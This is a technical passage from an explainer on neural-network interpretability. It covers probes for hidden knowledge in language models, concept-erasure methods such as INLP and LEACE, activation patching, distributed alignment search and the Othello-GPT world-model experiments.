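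Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, designed a test to get around this problem. They measure knowledge of a fact by how well a score ranks the possible answers to a single question:

K = share of (correct, incorrect) answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher

Being unsure about a question does not raise a model's K, because each pair concerns the same question. K works with any score, so researchers can use it to compare a model's hidden states with its output on equal terms. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its hidden states achieves a higher average K than every score computed from its output probabilities.

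"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the correct answer if it had not come up, and had another language model mark each candidate as right or wrong. A linear probe gave each candidate an internal score based on the model's hidden state after the question and that candidate.

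Two of the three external scores were the probability of generating the answer, with and without an adjustment for length. The third was the probability of the word "True" when a prompt asked the model whether the answer was correct. It was the best of the three in every setting. The table shows the paper's example of one model's scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

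| Candidate | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe gives all six candidates less than a 50% chance of being correct, so if used as a yes-or-no classifier, it would label them all incorrect. It still ranks them perfectly, and K depends only on the ranking.

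The probe had a higher average K than the best external score for all three models and all four types of question. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a rise from 0.5 to 0.7, and ranged from 14% for Meta's Llama to 57% for Google's Gemma. Llama's gap was small because it was comparatively good at judging answers when prompted, so it could still express much of what it failed to generate.

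On 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong candidate. The ranking can't have just reflected the model's probability of generating the answer, since that was tiny. It is also unlikely to have depended on the wording of the dataset's official answers, because the models themselves had generated the correct answers used to train the probe.

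The practical benefit is smaller than one might expect from a 40% gap. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the most probable of the sampled answers raised this to 22.3%, and letting the probe choose raised it to 23.7%. When the correct answer was added to the candidates if missing, the probe chose correctly 32.0% of the time, but a real user would not have that answer to add.

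### A verdict lost at the threshold

Burns and colleagues' adjusted threshold suggests a simpler explanation for some gaps between probes and answers, and an experiment from September 2026 tested that explanation directly. The researchers gave language models premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions, which were built on 30 logical structures, were valid. A single change made the rest invalid, such as a negation or a swap of two people's roles.

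Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its hidden states had an AUC of 0.964 on logical structures that were not in the probe's training data.

The apparently hidden knowledge also showed up in the model's output logits. Without any training, the logit margin, YES minus NO, ranked the conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. Valid conclusions mostly got higher margins than invalid ones, but every margin was positive, so the top answer was always YES. On average, the margins were 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold of zero.

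The researchers then fitted only a new threshold for the margin, using 29 of the structures and testing it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. They got the same accuracy by setting the threshold at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid. If the margins for valid and invalid conclusions follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.887 means that the best possible threshold would be about 80% accurate.

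The probe was right on 89.8% of the conclusions, 40 percentage points more than the model's answers. The misplaced threshold therefore accounts for 31 of those points, and information that the margin lacks accounts for the other nine.

Results with worked examples and with reasoning also support this explanation. With four worked examples in the prompt, the average margin was almost exactly at the threshold, and the model's top answer was correct 81.9% of the time. The AUC of the margin barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples had mostly moved the threshold without making the model much better at telling valid conclusions from invalid ones. When the model could reason at length before answering, accuracy rose to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's, so reasoning must have added something that moving the threshold could not.

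The researchers also varied the wording of the question, the names of the two answers and their order across five models. When the answers had meaningful names, accuracy depended almost entirely on how far the margins were from the threshold, while the ranking changed much less. Arbitrary names could reverse the ranking. When "B" stood for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the margin of a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options. An AUC that close to zero means that the model separated the cases almost perfectly but attached the wrong letters to them, which no threshold can correct.

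### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Comparing the probe, the margin and the answers separates three situations that look the same to someone who sees only wrong answers.

- The verdict is **miscalibrated** if the margin ranks the cases well but the threshold is in the wrong place. Access to the output scores is enough to recover it.
- It is **concealed** to the extent that a probe ranks the cases better than the margin does. Recovering this part takes access to hidden states, or a change in how the model computes its answer.
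- It is **absent**, as far as the test can tell, if neither the probe nor the margin does much better than chance. The researchers use the more careful word "undetected", since a different probe might succeed.

Each margin in the earlier two-number example has only one problem. The margin h2 + 5 is miscalibrated, and the margin h1 conceals the concept. Real models can have both problems, as Qwen3-0.6B did.

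To check that the comparison does not find hidden verdicts in every task, the researchers tried it on one the model could not do. They gave the model descriptions of mazes with proposed answers, worded so that the wording alone did not reveal which answers were wrong. A control probe that saw only the proposed answer scored exactly 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On mazes that took four to six steps, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the main probe 0.581, even after training on 1,600 trials. The researchers treat this as no detection, though 0.581 may reflect a small amount of information.

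On mazes of two or three steps, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704, a larger gap than in the logic task. The model had computed part of the answer, but most of that information was missing from its scores for YES and NO.

The logic task needed a similar check, because a false conclusion can sound implausible whatever the premises are. A probe given the conclusions without the premises had an AUC of 0.817 overall and 0.933 on the negated conclusions, so plausibility accounted for a good part of the 0.964. When the invalid conclusion swapped two people's roles, and so contained exactly the same words as the valid one, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. These cases are the best evidence that the model had related the conclusion to the premises.

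The gap between the probe and the margin was smaller in larger models of the same family:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when choosing only between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

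The 8B model wrote worse answers than the 4B model because it wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 responses. A researcher who scored only the written answers would have concluded that the larger model was worse at logic.

At 8B, the probe's advantage over the margin was 0.008, with a 95% interval that barely excludes zero. Both methods nearly solved the task, so there was little room for a larger advantage. The margin misranked about 2.0% of the valid-invalid pairs and the probe about 1.1%, so the probe removed almost half of the margin's errors. The researchers infer that access to output probabilities recovers nearly everything, which is true of the total score but not of these remaining errors.

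A probe can be right on many of the trials that a model gets wrong and still be only slightly more accurate overall. The 4B model got 82 of 1,200 trials wrong, and the probe was right on 63.4% of those, or about 52. But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, so it was also wrong on about 30 trials that the model had answered correctly. Replacing the model's answers with the probe's would have gained only 22 correct answers.

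### When the answer gives itself away

Asking a model to choose between YES and NO limits what its answer can reveal. Most studies of error detection let the model write an answer and then use a probe to predict whether that answer is correct. The same researchers also tried this, having the models write their own conclusions and asking two large language models to judge those conclusions.

A classifier given only ten visible features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness, outperformed the probes, which had appeared to work. For the 4B model, its AUC was 0.947 under strict marking, compared with 0.818 for the hidden states, and combining the two gave no improvement. The models usually failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which a reader can spot without looking inside the network.

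The results also depended on how the researchers marked the answers. When they marked by keywords, 15.7% of answers counted as correct, while the strict judges accepted only 5.5%. Whether an answer contains the right keywords depends partly on its length and style, which a probe can detect. With keyword marking, the probe therefore seems to predict correctness when it is partly detecting length and style.

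The difficulty of a question also helps predict whether the model will answer it correctly. In the same experiment, a baseline with four features, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted correctness better than every probe applied before the model had started its answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found something similar for factual questions. Once the baseline included the category of the question, hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by 2.4 percentage points overall, which is within the noise, and made it 2.5 points worse among questions about obscure subjects. The paper points out that a model has to represent its decision to refuse a question, because it makes that decision itself, but does not have to represent whether an answer is correct, which depends on facts outside the model.

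Different models also tend to find the same questions hard. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a given model would answer a question correctly, using hidden states produced by reading the question. On standard evaluations, classifiers trained on the model's own hidden states did no better than classifiers trained on those of other models. The researchers suggest that models get the same questions right so often that any knowledge private to one model would be hard to detect.

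These results seriously weaken the evidence from studies that compare answers to different questions, but have much less effect on studies that compare different answers to the same question, where difficulty is constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made both comparisons. When the baseline included question difficulty, hidden states from early in the model's reasoning added little to comparisons across questions, but they could still separate a correct answer from an incorrect one to the same question.

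### Whether the two main results conflict

The logic experiment's conclusion is that the gap between knowledge and expression is narrower than the phrase "hidden knowledge" suggests, while Gekhman and colleagues report a 40% gap. The experiments measured different things, so these results need not conflict. A misplaced threshold cannot explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, because K depends only on the order of the scores. Their gap is between two rankings, which puts it in the concealed category.

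K is similar enough to an AUC to compare the gaps roughly. In the logic task, the probe's AUC was 9% higher than the margin's for the smallest model and 1% higher for the largest. Gekhman and colleagues found much larger gaps, from 14% to 57%, in models about the same size as the largest one in the logic task. Larger models therefore do not close the gap on every kind of task.

One possible reason is that Gekhman and colleagues' questions were much harder for the models, which answered only about a fifth of them correctly, whereas the 8B model had almost mastered the logic task. The short mazes fit this explanation, since the small model could only partly solve them and the probe's AUC was 20% higher than the margin's. The gap between what a model represents and what it outputs may be largest when its knowledge is partial. The tasks also differ in that the logic prompts contained everything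 needed for the answer, while the factual questions required the model to recall something from training. No experiment has yet varied difficulty and the need for recall separately.

Both comparisons favour the probe because it learns from labelled examples, while the margin and the probability of "True" are used without training. Part of the gap might disappear if the output scores received the same training. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) tests a version of this by measuring how much hidden states add to a baseline that combines several kinds of output information. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states raised the AUC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task where correctness depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. Knowing which identifier was involved was enough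 for an AUC of 0.983 with Qwen on that task, which left little room for improvement. All four gains were small but statistically distinguishable from zero, which makes it unlikely that concealment is only an effect of untrained baselines.

Gekhman and colleagues' external scores came from models that judged each answer immediately. In the logic task, reasoning at length brought the small model's answers up to the level of the probe. If reasoning did the same for factual questions, the knowledge would be hidden only when the model had to answer immediately. This seems less likely for facts than for logic, because a model can't deduce who manufactured a bus, though reasoning might help it recall the right association.

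The logic experiment's correction applies to studies that compare a probe only with a model's written answers, so it does not apply to Gekhman and colleagues' study. Their result is good evidence that some models' internal rankings of facts differ from those implied by their output probabilities. It is weaker evidence about how large the difference would be against the best possible external score, because their definition covers every external score and they tested only three.

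### Fault detection in industrial robots

*FactoryBench* (2026) tests whether language models can interpret sensor readings from industrial robots, such as joint positions, torques and speeds. When asked whether a recording showed a fault, Qwen3-4B always answered yes, which was correct for 37% of the test items. A linear probe on its hidden states was right 83% of the time.

The hidden states carried information about faults because the input did, and training had not made that information any easier for a linear probe to extract. A classifier that used simple statistics of the sensor readings, such as the average and maximum of each channel, also reached 83%, and a probe on a network of the same design with random weights reached 84%. *FactoryBench* calls the result a failure to read out information that is present, and it looks like Qwen3-0.6B's behaviour in the logic task. But describing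 this information as something the model knew would also mean saying that the untrained network knew it.

*FactoryBench* compares the probe with the model's answers, but not with the ranking given by the model's scores for the two answers, so it does not show whether the model's verdict was miscalibrated or concealed. An engineer could correct a miscalibrated verdict by adjusting one threshold using a few labelled recordings, but would need to train a new classifier if the scores contained no useful information. In this case, the engineer could ignore the language model and use the sensor statistics directly.

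The researchers also asked the model which of six types of fault had occurred. It was right 13% of the time, slightly less than the 17% expected from guessing. The probe reached 49%, but a probe on the untrained network reached 52%, so the result is not evidence that the model had learned to recognise faults it could not name. Comparing the probe only with chance, or with the 30% reached from the sensor statistics, would have suggested that the model had learned this.

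## Removing a concept to see whether the output changes

Researchers can test whether a network uses a concept that a probe has found by deleting the concept's encoding partway through a run and letting the network finish. If the network uses the concept, behaviour that depends on it should get worse and other behaviour should stay about the same. If nothing changes, the network presumably did not need the concept.

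In the earlier two-number network, deleting plurality means setting h2 to zero. Real networks rarely encode a concept in a single entry, so a researcher has to find the encoding and then remove all of it and nothing else. Most disputes about these experiments are about whether the researcher succeeded.

### Projecting out a direction

A linear probe depends on a state h only through the weighted sum w · h. Projection subtracts the component of h that lies along w:

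h' = h − (w · h) w / |w|²

Suppose w = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1). Then w · h = 10 and |w|² = 25, so the edit subtracts 0.4 × (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves h' = (0.8, −0.6). The weighted sum is now 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. Applying the edit to any other state also makes its weighted sum zero, so this probe gives every edited state the same output.

A new probe might still detect plurality after the edit. Suppose the average plural state minus the average singular state is also (2, 1). The edit changes that difference to (0.8, −0.6), so the two groups still have different averages and a probe with those weights could partly separate them. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, projects out its direction, and repeats both steps on what is left until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label.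 In the two-number case, the second round removes the only remaining direction and turns every state into (0, 0), which erases all other information along with plurality.

Removing the direction (2, 1), the difference between the averages, would have made the averages equal in one step and left the other dimension intact. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared this method, called mean projection, with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word vectors. A single mean projection prevented linear probes from recovering gender about as well as INLP did, and it changed the rest of the space less. The number of rounds INLP needs therefore does not measure how many dimensions a concept occupies. According to *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026), that number can change with the coordinates used to describe the same states.

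### What each method guarantees

INLP guarantees that the probes it trained can no longer detect the concept. When the last probe fails, the researcher infers that all other linear probes would fail too, but INLP does not prove this.

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved an exact condition for linear probes. The following three statements are equivalent:

- Every class has the same average state.
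- Every entry of the state has zero covariance with the label.
- No linear predictor has a lower expected loss than a constant prediction, for any convex loss, such as log loss.

If all classes have the same average state, a linear probe trained with a convex loss cannot beat a constant prediction. The probe's average score for a class equals its score for the class's average state, so its average score is the same for every class. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over varying scores is at least the loss at their average, so always predicting that average does at least as well as the probe.

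Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the states least, in mean squared distance, among all edits that multiply the state by a matrix and add a constant. For a concept with two values, let μ be the overall average state, d the difference between the two class averages and Σ the covariance matrix of the states. If Σ is invertible, the general formula reduces to

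h' = h − d (v · (h − μ)) / (v · d), where v = Σ⁻¹d

Mean projection and LEACE both change each state only along d. Mean projection removes all variation in that direction, while LEACE keeps the part that can be predicted from the other directions, since that part has no linear relationship with the concept. Either method removes one dimension from the states when the concept has two values.

The guarantee covers only expected loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still be informative, as measured by AUC, when the class averages are equal. Suppose a state is a single number, with a value of 1 for 90% of plural subjects and −9 for the rest, and −1 for 90% of singular subjects and 9 for the rest. Both averages are zero, so LEACE would change nothing, yet a threshold at zero classifies 90% of subjects correctly and the AUC is 0.81.

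The guarantee applies to a dataset as a whole, not necessarily to each group within it. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender might be undetectable across all the biographies in a collection but still detectable among those of nurses. The guarantee also covers only linear probes. When they applied INLP to word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

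### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test what BERT relies on when it predicts words. They removed six grammatical and semantic properties, one at a time, from its 768-dimensional final hidden states. In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its accuracy was about 94% before any edit. Since almost any damage to a state can hurt performance, they also removed as many random directions as INLP had, as a control.

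| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
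| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a concept that a probe can decode but the model apparently doesn't use. A probe finds them far more often than guessing would, yet removing them slightly improved word prediction. This result holds only for the final layer and visible words. When the researchers hid the word, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions.

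Elazar and colleagues also concluded that probe accuracy does not predict how much a property matters. The rank correlation between accuracy and the damage from removing the property was less than 0.1 in magnitude (p = 0.87). But with only six properties, a correlation would have had to be almost 0.9 to be statistically significant. Raw accuracy is also hard to compare across properties, because always guessing the most common label scores 86% for named entities and 11% for grammatical relations. Ranking the properties by how far the probe beats that guess raises the correlation with damage to 0.77. The number of directions removed predicts the damage even better, ranking the six properties in exactly the same order.

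That last fact suggests that much of the damage came from the size of the edit. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties. With INLP, removing grammatical relations cut word accuracy to 8.7%, but removing random directions cut it to 4.7%, so the result was no evidence that the relations themselves mattered. With LEACE, accuracy fell only to 86.8%, compared with 93.7% for the random control. The gap was larger for fine-grained parts of speech, at 71.0% compared with 94.0%. BERT seems to use both properties, but much less than the first experiment implied.

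Different removal methods can make a concept appear to matter most at different layers. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time, INLP, which deleted 360 dimensions, had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE, which deleted 17, had its largest effect at layer 11.

### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested their edit before drawing conclusions about the network. They gave BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door" and edited its encoding of whether the subject is singular or plural. They then measured the edit's effects using separate "validation" probes trained on different data.

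Completeness measures how close the validation probe's output comes to the intended result. If the edit is meant to change singular to plural and the probe then gives plural a 90% probability, completeness is 0.9. If the edit is meant to delete the concept, the probe should give each value 50%. A 90–10 split is 0.4 away from that target. The score doubles this distance to put it on a scale from 0 to 1, then subtracts it from 1, which gives a completeness of 0.2.

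Selectivity is how little the edit changes the probe's output for another property, here the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). This differs from the selectivity used with control tasks, which compares a probe's accuracy on real and random labels. Canby and colleagues define reliability as the harmonic mean of the two scores, so an edit that does nothing scores zero despite its perfect selectivity.

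| Edit at BERT's final layer | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (changes the value, linear) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (changes the value, non-linear) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP (deletes) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (deletes) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Each method has an adjustable strength. Stronger edits are generally more complete, but past some point they also disturb the other property more. No method was reliable at every layer. The non-linear edits did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12.

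The comparison between AlterRep and INLP is the most informative because both use the same trained classifiers. INLP removes the directions those classifiers learned, while AlterRep moves the state across their decision boundaries. Canby and colleagues explain the difference in scores by noting that a state with the opposite number corresponds to a real sentence, with "boys" in place of "boy". No English sentence has a subject without number, so deletion produces a kind of state that neither BERT nor the validation probe has encountered.

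This explanation also makes the low completeness scores weaker evidence that the concept survived deletion, though they are still good evidence that deletion produces unnatural states. Completeness depends on how confident the validation probe is about each state, even when it is wrong. If the probe gave 90% to singular or plural at random after a deletion, regardless of the real subject, no information about the subject's number would remain, yet completeness would still be 0.2.

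### When the output stays the same

If an edit leaves the output unchanged, the network may still use the concept through an encoding that the edit missed. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) trained classifiers to name pictures that differed in layout, shape and edge. After one round of INLP aimed at layout, probes mostly failed to detect layout, but the classifiers still told apart categories that differed only in layout. More rounds damaged everything. They could not tell whether the edit had failed or the classifiers had never used the encoding that the probes found.

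Non-linear erasure can close part of this gap. After the method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) removed gender from representations of biographies, three other kinds of non-linear classifier predicted gender only 0.6 to 3.1 points more accurately than always guessing the most common label. The same classifiers still predicted the person's profession with 73–75% accuracy. But such tests cover only the classifiers someone has tried. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every non-linear decoder without damaging other information, since a representation could in principle contain the concept in encrypted form.

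Another possibility is that later layers make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. The researchers replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, and measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's original top word. Often a later attention layer contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower that word's score, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

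In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. The amount made up varied greatly from one word to the next and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed.

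Possibly 30% of this repair happens without a backup mechanism. Before the readout, the network divides the state by a measure of its size. Removing a head whose output pointed in the same direction as the others' makes the state smaller, so the division amplifies what remains. McGrath and colleagues warn that a weak effect from removing a component does not show that the component is unimportant.

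Those two studies removed components, but networks can also recover removed concepts. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could detect them again, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. The later layers could have rebuilt the information from neighbouring words or from non-linear traces left after the removal.

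Belrose and colleagues address this problem with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer in turn so that later layers cannot restore the concept in linear form. They scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven language models. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this raised the average loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions at every layer left it at 0.69.

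### When the output changes for another reason

The random control rules out the possibility that any edit of that size would have done the same damage, but the edit may still have damaged something that merely correlates with the concept. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a probe may rely on correlated features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Removing the probe's direction then damages features the network needs for its task.

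Suppose a state has two entries, t for the task and c for the concept, and the network decides only by the sign of t. If the two correlate in the training data, the probe for the concept might learn the weights (1, 2). Projecting out that direction changes t to

t' = (4t − 2c) / 5

For a state with t = 1 and c = 3, t' is −0.4, and the network's decision flips. The edit has made the network's output depend on a concept that previously had no effect on it, and a researcher would take the drop in accuracy as evidence that the network had used the concept before the edit.

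LEACE has the same problem. It must reduce the covariance between every entry and the concept to zero, so if t correlates with the concept, LEACE must change t as well. A better remedy is to fit the edit on data where the researcher has balanced the concept against the task, as Canby and colleagues did for their validation probes.

An edit can also produce a state that never occurs in ordinary use. In the scrubbing experiment, the loss of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model rose from 0.64 to 3.57 bits per byte. A predictor that uses only token frequencies would score 2.66. Removing part-of-speech information should not make a model worse than that, so some of the damage probably came from abnormal states that the later layers could not handle. The same was true of two of the other six models. *MANCE* (2026) tries to avoid this by allowing only edits that keep a state among those that occur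 naturally.

The two-number network can show how badly such a state can mislead. Suppose that

margin = h1 + 10 (1 − |h2|)

On every real sentence, h2 is either 1 or −1, so the second term is zero and plurality has no effect on the answer. Deleting plurality sets h2 to zero, which adds 10 to the margin and, if h1 is small, makes the network answer YES every time. The network therefore appears to depend heavily on a concept it does not use. Changing h2 from 1 to −1 instead produces a state that occurs on real sentences, and the margin does not change.

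## Swapping and steering internal states

Erasing a concept often leaves a hidden state that no input would produce. Researchers can reduce this problem by replacing the state with one the network computed on another input. Replacing the state also allows a more specific prediction than erasing the concept. If the network uses the concept, its output should change to the answer that fits the concept's new value, rather than just get worse.

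### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

The language model GPT-2 Small completes the prompt "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research suggested that attention heads in the middle of the network detect whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening sentence, and that later heads use this information to copy the other name.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked for the position information by patching between this prompt and a version that begins "Then, John and Mary". The right answer is still "Mary", but the repeated name now comes first. The experiment takes three runs:

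1. Run the network on the original prompt and store its hidden state after layer 8, at the last token.
2. Run it on the reordered prompt and record the scores of the two names.
3. Run it on the reordered prompt again, but replace the state after layer 8 at the last token with the stored one. Let the remaining layers finish and record the scores.

In the original prompt, the name to avoid is the second one. If the stored state carries that position, the later heads in the third run should avoid "Mary", the second name in the reordered prompt, and copy "John".

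The score is based on the logit margin, "Mary" minus "John". It averages about 3.5 in normal runs, which means odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name. The effect of the patch is the share of this margin that it removes:

share removed = 1 − (margin with the patch / margin without it)

A patch that has no effect scores 0%, one that leaves the names tied scores 100%, and a score above 100% means the network now prefers the wrong name. Patching the whole state removed 123.6% of the margin on average and changed the answer in 54.8% of cases. Because the prompts differ only in the order of the names, the patch can only have transferred information that depends on that order.

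*How to use and interpret activation patching (2024)* recommends measuring effects in logits because most effects add up in logits, while probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold. Suppose there are only two candidate answers, the right one's logit is 3.5 higher, and two patches applied in turn each reduce that gap by 1.75. The first patch lowers the probability of the right answer from 97% to 85%, and the second lowers it to 50%. In an experiment on factual recall, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models (2023)* found that the last token of the subject's name looked considerably more important when measured by probability than by logits.

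The direction of the patch matters too. Copying a state from a run that works into one that doesn't, called denoising, tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way, called noising, tests whether the state is necessary. Suppose two parts of a network both carry a fact and either is enough for the right answer. Denoising either part restores the answer, but noising just one leaves it unchanged. If the network needs both parts, noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising just one doesn't restore it. Patching in only one direction could therefore miss a part that the network uses.

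When no suitable second prompt exists, researchers sometimes set the state to zero. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, includes this option but warns that zeroing creates states outside the normal range.

### Testing whether a network follows an algorithm

An interchange intervention is a patch that tests a hypothesis about how a network computes its answer. The researcher writes an algorithm with intermediate steps and proposes that part of the hidden state holds the result of one step. If the hypothesis is right, swapping that part between two inputs should change the network's output in the same way that swapping the step's result changes the algorithm's output.

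In one standard task, a network receives four items and must determine whether comparing items 1 and 2 for equality gives the same answer as comparing items 3 and 4. The proposed algorithm makes both comparisons and then checks whether the results match.

| Run of the algorithm | Items 1 and 2 equal? | Items 3 and 4 equal? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | yes | no | NO |
| Source input | no | yes | NO |
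| Base input, with the left-hand result from the source | no | no | YES |

Neither input gives YES by itself, so the network can't pass this test by repeating the source's answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Guessing would score about 50% on a task with two balanced answers.

To run the test, the researcher has to know which part of the state to swap. A concept may lie along a direction that mixes many entries, so swapping individual entries can miss it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the direction from data. For a single direction v of length 1, a swap from state s into state h is

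h' = h + (v · s − v · h) v

This gives h the same component along v as s has and leaves the rest of h unchanged. DAS freezes the network, runs many swaps, and adjusts v to raise the probability of the algorithm's answer. For a result that needs more than one dimension, it learns a rotation of the whole state and swaps several of the rotated coordinates. The researcher then measures accuracy on new pairs.

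Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, report that DAS showed a simple network carrying out the comparison algorithm exactly, though only along mixed directions. They also used DAS to look for name position in GPT-2, where a single direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reached about 70% accuracy. Searching each attention head in that layer separately gave 0%, and searching the two most important heads together gave less than 20%. The information was spread over many heads, so a failed swap in one head did not show that the head played no part.

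### Othello-GPT

Board games are a good test of these methods because the rules determine exactly how the output should change after an edit. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of other discs, which can change many times during a game.

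Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million randomly generated Othello games. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as A4 or H6, without the board or the rules. The model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, they trained another copy on data that excluded all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate on the full range of games was only 0.02%.

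Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Non-linear probes misclassified as few as 1.7% of squares, compared with at least 25% when the same probes were used on an untrained network. Because linear probes did much worse, they concluded that the network encoded the board non-linearly.

To test whether the network used this encoding, they gradually changed the hidden state until the probe predicted a different colour for one chosen square. They edited the state at the latest move in several successive layers, because after an edit at a single layer, later layers could still use information about the original board. In one example, the probe predicted the original colour again one layer after the edit.

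Li and colleagues compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N highest-scoring moves, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. Over 1,000 test cases, the average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No game in the training data led to such a board, so the network could not have been reproducing moves memorized from one.

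Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found the simpler encoding described earlier, which records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. This encoding made the model's representation of the board much easier to edit. Instead of repeatedly adjusting the internal state, they added a multiple of the probe's "mine", "theirs" or "empty" direction for the square at each layer.

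| Edit | Errors with no edit | Errors with the non-linear method | Errors after adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

This is strong evidence that the network uses the board encoding. Changing one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal, depending on the rest of the board, and the network's predictions changed to match. An edit that only disrupted the network, or only raised the score of one move, would not produce that match.

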